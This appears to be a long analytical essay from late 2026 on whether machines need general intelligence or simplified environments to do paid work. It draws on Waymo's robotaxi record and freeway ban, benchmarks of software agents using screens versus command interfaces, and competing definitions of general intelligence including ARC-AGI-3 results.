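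If they are right that no agent has general intelligence, it makes little sense to ask whether AI needs it. But their argument applies to people too. A taxi driver needs roads, signs and a car with pedals that fit human feet, and Langlois notes that the American road system was designed for human drivers. So an environment that nobody has narrowed has to mean the setting in which people already do the work, not one without any order. By this standard, a robotaxi on an ordinary paved street doesn't benefit from narrowing, because human taxi drivers use the same street.

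The battery example also leaves out that generality comes in degrees. A standard battery works in torches, radios and clocks, while another may fit only one maker's torch. Neither can light anything by itself, but we can still reasonably call the standard one more general. We can judge machines the same way by changing a machine's setting, but not the machine, and measuring how far its performance falls. If it falls only a little across a wide range of settings, most of the ability belongs to the machine.

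### Robotaxis in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo leads the American robotaxi market by a wide margin. It ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026.

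Waymo discloses little about where its vehicles are. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates from September 2026. These are the six largest fleets in those estimates.

| Metropolitan area | Vehicles | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
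| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |

Adding Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston, which had smaller fleets, brings the total to about 3,500 square kilometres, a little over twice the area of Greater London. The service area keeps growing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an expansion in late October added about 650 square kilometres within a week.

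People still help Waymo's cars when they get stuck. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses Waymo's report to the Californian regulator for the third quarter of 2026. The cars completed 4.08 million rides, and remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about 4 times per 100 rides, so at least 96 rides in 100 finished without such a stop.

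Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo said earlier in the year that it employs only 70 remote assistants, and that each depot has about 70 staff who charge, clean and maintain the cars. Many taxi drivers do this work themselves, so a cost comparison has to include the depots. It should also include empty driving, since 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard. Passengers choose the service at its current price, but that doesn't show that the price covers the cost.

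Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record on city streets. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles, which found 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the rate of all crashes with injuries at 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. In its own study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage, with 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that drivers must report to the police.

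Waymo's researchers compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads, mostly surface streets. That is the right comparison for a passenger choosing a taxi in one of those cities, but we can't infer from it how the cars would perform elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) cites experts who have the same reservation about the industry's crash data.

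Waymo's freeway service shows how driverless cars can fail when their setting changes. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts that the company began carrying passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after cars had driven into construction zones, recalled almost its whole fleet in June to fix the software, and returned to the freeways in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway service in all its other markets.

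Waymo's engineers knew about construction zones and had spent months working on them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven further incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a crash or injury. Anticipating a type of hazard is evidently not enough if road crews can arrange the cones, lorries and signs in countless ways.

AutoSpies also describes a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo stopped when an officer told it to. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of him, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. Most human drivers would have remembered that the officer was still there.

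CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other difficulties, including flooded streets, stopped school buses, a power cut and the traffic around a fireworks display. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas after cars drove into floodwater in May. In effect, the company restricts where and when its cars drive when it finds conditions they cannot handle, and lifts the restrictions once it believes it has fixed the problem.

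Its American competitors also face limits. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 10 p.m. until October 2026, when the company extended the service to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was seeing pets in the dark. At the end of that month, Tesla's permitted zone in Houston covered roughly 650 square kilometres. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, needed a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicles before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas.

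### Do new cities mean more generality?

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. The company plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. This expansion might mean that the cars depend less on a simplified environment or that they are becoming more general, but it might mean neither.

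According to El Español, people first drive Waymo's cars around each city to map the streets, and then specialists test them. If Waymo did this in every city in the world, at the same cost each time, robotaxis would cover more and more of the world's taxi rides without the cars getting any better at coping with an unfamiliar city. The company's expansion could therefore come largely from spending. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that Waymo recently borrowed $5 billion and wants five times as many vehicles within 14 months.

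Money probably doesn't explain all of Waymo's expansion. A system that had to relearn driving in each city could hardly have gone from a few markets to 15 in about two years, so the cars must carry over most of what they have learned about traffic lights, cyclists and parked vans. The best evidence would be how much engineering and testing Waymo does in a new city before offering its first driverless ride there. If that amount is shrinking from city to city, the cars are becoming more general drivers.

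It would also be useful if Waymo published its rate of remote help separately for old and new cities. Across California the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in the second and third quarters of 2026, which suggests neither progress nor decline. But the statewide rate combines familiar and unfamiliar streets, so it can't show any difference between them.

Driving in bad weather would be a better test than expanding to another sunny suburb. Floridi's village school bus had to cope with snow and country lanes, and Waymo designed its newest vehicle, the Ojai, partly for snowy roads. If Waymo's cars carried passengers through a Denver winter in the same conditions as human taxi drivers, they would have overcome one of their limits. The freeway ban restored a limit that Waymo had lifted a year earlier. Overall, the cars probably need fewer restrictions on where and when they drive than they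 did in 2024 and are somewhat more general drivers, but the number of cities they serve makes both changes look larger than they are.

A robotaxi that could drive anywhere would still be a specialised system, because it could not carry a suitcase upstairs or do the company's accounts. It would match taxi drivers without general intelligence or a simplified environment, as a critic of the claim would predict. But taxi driving is only one occupation, and it is unusually favourable to automation because the cost of preparing the cars is spread over millions of similar rides.

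### What limits narrowing

Suppose it would cost £20,000 to make a family's kitchen simple enough for a cleaning robot. If the family now pays a cleaner £30 a week, the conversion would take about 13 years to pay for itself, even if the robot were free. A restaurant that spends £1,500 a week on the same kind of work would recover the money in 14 weeks. Volume matters in Langlois's railway example too, since laying track across the American West became worthwhile only once enough people were moving there.

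Who owns the setting also matters. A factory owner who rebuilds the factory floor pays for it and keeps the savings. On a public road, the expense and the savings fall to different people. Waymo would benefit if every road crew in California marked closed lanes the same way, but the crews would have to do the extra work, and Waymo cannot order them to.

Langlois wrote in 2002 that changing the environment is almost always cheaper than building something that adapts to a complex one. He also gave road transport as an example of work that would be costly to automate or not worth automating. City streets now look like an exception to his rule. Waymo adapted its cars to existing streets and declined the roads and conditions that the cars could not handle. When thousands of independent people share a setting, improving the machine may be cheaper than persuading them all to change.

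Some variation is beyond anyone's control. Storms still hit a city that has improved its drains. A hospital can standardise its beds, corridors and medicine trolleys, but its patients still differ in weight, pain and willingness to be moved. A nurse helping a frightened man out of bed has to respond to what he does next, and the hospital can't make him predictable without giving him worse care.

Other people's homes combine nearly all these problems. Langlois points out that reaching into a refrigerator and picking out an egg is easy for a person but very hard for a mechanical arm. The robot also has to find the refrigerator and move whatever is in front of the eggs. Cleaners, carers and plumbers do similar tasks in houses they have never seen, so a robot that did the same would give the clearest evidence of what machines can do without a simplified environment.

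To show that a robot can do housework in homes that haven't been adapted for it, developers would need to test it in homes they had neither visited nor used for training, chosen regardless of tidiness. The residents would set ordinary jobs, such as clearing the table after dinner, and a paid cleaner would do the same jobs for comparison. The developers would report every attempt, including those in which a person took over the controls. A filmed demonstration in a house the developers had prepared would be much weaker evidence, because someone might already have removed the difficulties.

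Even where narrowing is possible, it can remove something buyers want. Ford's system depended on making identical cars, since every variation slowed the line. Langlois mentions two similar attempts to redesign personal service. Cash machines reduced the number of bank tellers, but the automats of the 1950s, restaurants where customers took their food from a machine, failed to replace waiters. Customers get the same banknotes from a machine as from a teller, but many diners apparently considered a waiter's service part of the meal.

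## Changing office and online work to suit software agents

An office looks easier to simplify than a road or a kitchen because so much office work already happens on computers. A software agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating programs. It can open the same invoice file a clerk would and undo most of its edits, and another program can check the totals. One could therefore argue that computer work is already a simplified environment, which is why AI has advanced faster there than in housework.

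But this setting is easy rather than narrowed, because clerks have the same files and undo button as the agent. The convenient features of computer work also have limits. An invoice doesn't record a discount that the supplier promised over lunch. An agent can't take back an email that a client has read. An automatic check covers only what its designer thought of. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looked only at the stops would also accept a driving route.

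### Why programming suits machines

Programming has these features to an unusual degree. Source code is text, and much of what a programmer needs to know is in the same folder. Version control software keeps earlier versions of a project, so a failed attempt is easy to undo. Tests run quickly and show which part of the program broke, so an agent can find and correct its mistakes without asking anyone.

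The same features make it easier to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This requires a way to score many attempts with little effort, which software tests provide. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in computer use to similar methods, in which developers automatically generate tasks, set up the software and check the results.

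Suppose a manager asks her assistant to invite "the usual people" to a budget meeting. The assistant knows that one department sends somebody only if he telephones first, and that the finance director's deputy should come this year because she is about to take over. No file contains this, and no program can check whether the guest list is right. A software agent could send every invitation correctly and still invite the wrong people. A new employee would have the same difficulty on his first day, but he would ask a colleague and learn these things within a few months.

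METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to measure how much untidy conditions matter. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers also scored the longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties each had. These properties, such as limited resources, a novel situation and an environment that changes during the work, tend to make real work harder than test tasks.

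Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success rose at a similar rate on both, and showed no sign of levelling off on the messier tasks. If that pattern holds elsewhere, models will be able to do messy work too, though later than tidy work.

None of METR's tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, however, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The philosopher Toby Ord adds, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that a program could grade every task. So even the messiest tasks were tidier than the manager's guest list, and we can't tell from METR's trend how quickly machines will learn to draw up such a list.

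### What firms can standardise

People use most software through a graphical interface of windows, menus and buttons. A firm can instead let an agent use an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another in a fixed format, or a command line, which accepts typed instructions. Emergence AI's *Beyond the Browser* mentions Jira, a program for tracking work, in which an agent can create a ticket by filling in a web page or by sending a request to the API. An agent that uses the API does not have to deal with variation on screen, such as a button that moved in the last update or a pop-up that covers it, but it still has to decide what the ticket should say.

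Shared standards let agents connect to different programs in the same way. If 20 kinds of agent each need a separate connector to 50 programs, that takes 1,000 connectors. If all of them follow one standard, each agent and each program needs only its own half of the connection, for a total of 70 pieces of software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the best-known standard of this kind. It gives agents a common way to find out what a program can do and to request it. But it does not standardize how programs record information, so one accounting package may record a refund as a negative invoice and another as a credit note.

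A website can publish its prices, sizes and stock levels in labelled fields alongside the page that people see. A software agent can then read them without handling a different layout for every shop, though it may still have to work out whether one shop's "medium" is another's "large".

Firms can also write down what their employees know. A software agent that reads a page listing who attends budget meetings gets the same answer each time, whereas employees may give different answers, and the right person to ask may be on holiday. The work is slow because the page goes out of date and, as Polanyi's paradox implies, employees can't put everything they know into words.

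Finally, a firm can standardise the way people hand over work. A designer who now receives emails asking for "something fresh for spring" could insist on a form with fields for the size, wording and deadline. Requests would vary less, and fewer would arrive incomplete. But somebody still has to turn a vague idea into entries on the form, so part of the designer's job moves to the person making the request. If that person is a paying customer, the service the firm sells no longer includes that part of the job.

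### The same work through two interfaces

Researchers can measure an interface's effect by giving a model the same tasks through different interfaces. "SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" (2024) found that a language model fixed more software bugs with viewing and editing commands designed for it than with only an ordinary command line. Later comparisons have given more mixed results.

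*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that browsed ordinary web pages with agents that used one of three alternatives, two based on APIs and one on a searchable index of the pages' text. Agents using the alternatives scored 9 points higher on average on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong answers. On search tasks, agents using two of the three alternatives also needed only a fifth to a half as many tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge. But agents did poorly on vague requests whichever interface they used.

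*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents on desktop tasks, first with the screen alone and then with MCP tools as well. With the tools, most models were more accurate and needed fewer steps, but the agents often did not use them. On the project page, no listed agent has a tool-invocation rate above 37 percent with a limit of 50 steps. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) finds that whether the extra tools help or hurt depends on how well the model decides when to use them.

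In the most careful comparison so far, software agents completed more tasks by using the screen than by using commands. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, with the same goal, starting state and final check for each task. The screen agents saw screenshots and could only click, drag and type. The command agents had to use ready-made commands from a toolkit called CLI-Anything and could not edit the output files directly. By screen, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 59.1 percent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9 percent. Both models completed 24.3 percent by command.

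The newer GPT-5.5 did best with commands, at 48.2 percent. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of its failures and attributed 94 percent of them to commands that were missing or did not work as described. In the sound editor Audacity, for instance, agents using the screen could add chapter labels through the usual menu, but the toolkit had no reliable way to do it. The researchers then had the missing commands repaired and reran the tests.

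| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 (%) | Original commands, GPT-5.5 (%) | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Presentations | 78.1 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
| Communication | 70.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

The last column is too favourable because the repairs drew on the checks that decide whether a task has succeeded. Even with this advantage, working through the screen still gave better results in web work, spreadsheets and presentations.

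The repairs also show that this kind of narrowing depends on engineers' work. Before the repairs, the toolkit could meet only 37.6 percent of the requirements in the final checks. Engineers have to write a command for every operation an agent may need, test it, and revise it when the program changes. This is the same difficulty described in the premise about the cost of preparation, except that engineers now prepare the software instead of the machine.

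The toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used, CLI-Anything, probably explains much of the poor performance of commands in their experiment, so the result is weak evidence against program interfaces in general. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, also tested CLI-Anything, in eight desktop programs, and found a success rate of only 17.4 percent. Agents that wrote code for the programs' own developer interfaces reached 68.5 percent.

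Wu and colleagues also kept the agents and tasks the same and changed only the software release. They tested two models on six programs, and in all 12 combinations the newest release gave better results than the oldest. The largest gains came in QGIS, a program for making maps, where Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 to 65 percent. In one task the agent had to colour countries by the size of their economies, using bands of equal width. With the old release it had to construct eleven bands one by one, and it failed after using 662,000 tokens. The new release has a single operation for this, and the same agent succeeded with 36,000 tokens.

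Developers made those changes because human users and programmers wanted them, not to suit AI. This is a software example of Floridi's point that enveloping builds up for other reasons. The success rates are somewhat inflated because a task counted as done if any of three attempts passed.

When Wu and colleagues built an interface for agents, the success rate was less than 4 percentage points higher than with the developer interfaces, but token use fell by about 73 percent. Adding commands for whole goals, such as a complete sequence of formatting steps, brought the better of the two models to a 74.5 percent success rate. If a program already has a decent developer interface, building another for agents mostly makes the work cheaper. A large saving could still lead a buyer to choose an agent over a person.

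Aggarwal and Welleck gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same operations either as buttons on a screen or as text commands, and found little difference in performance. Across four tasks, which included navigating a simulated building and marking objects in a video, the scores were within 4 points of each other, and the models did better with the screen in two of the four. These were not office tasks, and the researchers had designed the screens themselves, so the models did not have to deal with cluttered software such as an old payroll program. But Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a 2026 test by the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

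Zhou and colleagues also tested written instructions. They added step-by-step directions, with menu paths and the order of actions, to 176 of the screen tasks. GPT-5.4 needed about a fifth less time, but its success rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 percent. The directions explained how to use the software. Notes on which customers get a discount might help more, because an agent can't discover that by exploring menus.

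### How far adoption has gone

The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mostly indirect and suggests that interfaces for agents are still patchy. Wu and colleagues write that most desktop programs have no general-purpose command line, and that existing ones often cover only a few functions, such as import and export. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent that operates software through the screen, notes that much of the software in use has neither an API nor an MCP connection.

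Cost is one obstacle. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* calls wide adoption of web APIs uncertain because sites must pay to develop and maintain them. Much of the saving would go to others, as it would if road crews marked closed lanes for Waymo's benefit. Some sites would even lose money. A travel site funded by adverts and sponsored listings, for example, has little reason to help an agent that reads only the prices.

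Access rules are another obstacle. Mobile apps often restrict outside access to their APIs, and old systems may have none, according to The Decoder's report on a comparison by Microsoft's researchers. The researchers advise firms without usable APIs to start with agents that use the screen and move to APIs as they become available. Websites can also block automated visitors. OSWorld 2.0 uses purpose-built copies of 31 online services, partly to avoid such blocks and the constant layout changes on real sites.

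Firms have security reasons for caution too. Emergence AI points out that an agent in a company must first get through single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, which exist to keep strangers out. Once it has access, it can cause accidental damage. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret key left in one of the files. An API could limit what an agent can access, but if badly designed, it would let the agent make such mistakes faster.

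### Agents that use ordinary screens

An agent that can use any program a person can use does not need anyone to build an interface for it. OpenAI claims that its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is the best in the world at this kind of work, citing online forms, customer records and calendars as examples. The claim that computer use is nearly solved has some support on short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5 percent of the tasks in the corrected version of the original OSWorld test. These tasks take a person about two minutes each.

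OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's policy, collects receipts from an email account and charges from a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit.

The test produces two scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The results below come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a company that helped develop the test, as of late November 2026. The one exception is the row for Claude Fable 5.1, which comes from the tracking site Steel.dev.

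| Model | Fully completed (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, best entry | 44.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's own run | 41.7 | 77.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry at the same effort | 31.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, best in June 2026 | 20.6 | 54.8 |

These results are not strictly comparable. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and the test changed between its June and August releases, which may be why Claude Opus 5 has two such different entries. For GPT-6 Astra, Steel.dev lists only a partial score, 72.6 percent, which OpenAI measured on a subset of the tasks. Even allowing for these differences, the improvement since June is large, but the best models still finish fewer than half of the tasks.

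A high partial score may be of little use to a buyer. In the best Claude Opus 5 entry, tasks the agent did not fully complete earned about 60 percent of their checkpoints on average. An accounts department will probably send back an expense claim that is 60 percent right, and somebody has to work out which claims are wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best run, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. A person paid $45 an hour would earn $72 in 1.6 hours. Prices may be falling quickly, however. Steel.dev lists an agent from the company Simular at $15.70 per task and 28.25 percent full completion, or about $56 per completed task. Simular reported those figures itself and is another contributor to the test.

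According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the models it tested had little trouble with individual actions, such as using buttons and menus, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them. An agent using an API would still have to notice that a new email has changed the claim, or that two receipts contradict each other. For strong models, simplifying the interface therefore now removes only the less troublesome part of the variation. Firms could remove some of the rest by writing down what employees know and insisting on complete requests, but those measures require more work from people and are harder to sell as a software upgrade.

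OSWorld 2.0 is also a somewhat simplified setting, with copied websites and a simulated user who answers questions. "Screen" agents don't always rely on the screen, either. In the test, GPT-5.5 devoted 78 percent of its effort to code, APIs and files, and it did worse when a requirement appeared only in the visible steps of a program. Much of this success therefore depends on structure that programmers had already built into computers for their own use.

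Screen agents nevertheless support the idea that more capable machines need less narrowing. Aggarwal and Welleck recall that two years ago such agents struggled to click in the right place and lagged far behind agents with APIs made for the task. Developers have since trained models on large collections of software, and the same model now works across word processors, banks' websites and sound editors. How general these models are depends on how well they handle programs outside those collections, such as a booking system written for one small hotel.

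## General intelligence: the kind the argument needs and how much current systems have

An agent that can work out the hotel's booking system by itself has some of what the argument calls general intelligence. Researchers measure this ability in very different ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another, so whether the AI of late 2026 meets the claim's first condition depends a good deal on the measure used.

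### Three ways to measure generality

The simplest way to measure general intelligence is to count what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories, and each contributes up to 10 percent of the total. This total can hide a missing ability. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90 percent, even though it would start every workday with no memory of the day before.

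In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
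- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

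Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what it observes. That makes the formula more demanding than a list of known tasks. But the formula is hard to use because no program can calculate K for every environment. The weights also have little to do with paid work. If it takes a million bits to describe a hospital ward, the ward's weight is 2 to the power of minus one million. A machine could therefore fail in every workplace and lose almost nothing from its score.

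François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a third measure in 2019. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two people reach the same standard in Portuguese, one after 50 lessons and the other after 500, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already spoke Spanish. The measure also accounts for how much new situations differ from the ones the learner practised. Chollet measures efficiency because developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so skill alone is a poor guide to how the system will cope with something new.

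### A system that has practised everything

Suppose a company trains System A on all 5,000 kinds of task its clients' offices do. System A gets 95 percent of the work right, while System B gets 85 percent right. The government then introduces a new customs declaration. System A gets every one of these declarations wrong until engineers have spent three months collecting examples and retraining it. System B reads the official guidance, has a clerk correct 20 drafts, and then gets 90 percent right.

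System A is still well ahead on a count of tasks, as its average falls only from 95 to 94.98 percent. System B is more intelligent on Chollet's measure, because System A's skill came from a great deal of practice and didn't carry over. Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give System B the higher score too, because it covers countless environments that nobody listed. But the formula doesn't account for how much training each system received, so a developer could raise a system's score by building in more knowledge.

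Researchers at Duke University saw a similar result when they helped to test Claude Opus 4.6 on computer games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the model scored 97.1 percent on a game it knew, using a harness that people had written by hand, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Much of the skill evidently came from the harness.

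The premise about unfamiliar cases needs a measure of intelligence close to Chollet's, because a machine with a very long list of skills, like MIRI's Kludge AI, may still fail at a new task.

But Chollet's measure counts too much against the machine. A language model has read far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and he would count all of it as experience. The buyer of a customs service cares how much extra preparation the model needs before it can start on his declarations, not how much it read beforehand. Each new kind of work requires more of that preparation, whereas all the model's customers share the cost of its original training. For the argument, then, only preparation for a particular task or workplace should count.

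Learning quickly isn't enough either, because an apprentice who picks up each trade within a week but never gets past mediocre won't replace anyone. So a machine is general in the relevant sense to the extent that it can learn unfamiliar kinds of work to a standard buyers accept, with about as much instruction and practice as a competent new employee would need.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people do not have general intelligence. They point to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet a program that plays much better is not particularly hard to write. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people,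 who are bad at it. Evolution gave people skills that helped them survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and their intelligence feels general to them because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of this argument from LeCun that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and add that it would hardly matter if it were true, because people have little time, memory or attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

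They are right that practical limits matter more here. With unlimited time and paper, a carpenter could carry out the steps of a chess program by hand and beat Carlsen, but one game would take him several centuries, which is too slow for paid work.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. Apart from the name and the superhuman standard, this is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge.

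The argument about paid work is compatible with most of this, since it doesn't depend on people being able to learn every possible task. Paid work consists largely of tasks that people can learn, because employers have mostly had only people to hire. That range is the right one for this argument, even if it is a tiny and arbitrary part of all possible problems. Replacing the word "general" with "as adaptable as people are across the work that people do" would not weaken the premises. Requiring SAI would be too strict, since a machine can match people at a job without exceeding them.

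The objection matters more where Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will win. They give the example of AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its makers designed and trained it for that task. They don't expect a machine that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to beat a specialist at either, because the two tasks would compete for the machine's limited capacity. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no algorithm does better than the others on average when all possible problems count equally. The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because their formula gives simple environments more weight. The point about limited capacity is stronger, because it applies to any machine that someone has to build and run.

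If specialist systems do outcompete general ones, the claim holds only if a general learner produces them. For example, a machine might learn bookkeeping in a week while a copy of it learns paralegal work. Afterwards neither may be much use at the other's job, but the learner they both started from was general. The claim would be doubtful if engineers had to design each specialist separately and could still afford to do so for most of the economy.

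### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known attempt to test adaptation directly is ARC-AGI-3. It was developed by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded and whose tests are based on his ideas. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a collection of original turn-based games, made by human designers, that come with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. Players must try actions and watch how the board changes to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then apply what they have learned to harder levels.

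According to The Decoder, people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135 of them. This doesn't mean that any given person would score 100 percent, because the scoring compares AI with good players. For each game, the standard comes from the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. The score on a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the person took 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets 25 percent for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves that change the state of the game count as actions. Most of the ten human players would themselves score below 100 percent under these rules.

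Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37 percent at the launch in March 2026, the highest score The Decoder reported for a leading model.

Scores then rose faster than almost anyone could have predicted from the launch. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the results for three models that followed, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers September, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December results. The table's middle column shows scores on the harness ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and the last column shows scores with the memory features that a model's own provider offers.

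| Model | ARC Prize's common harness (%) | Provider's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3 | 100 |
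| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2 | – |

ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the earlier models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it had to line up the container and then dip it to reproduce a picture. Models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves as a result.

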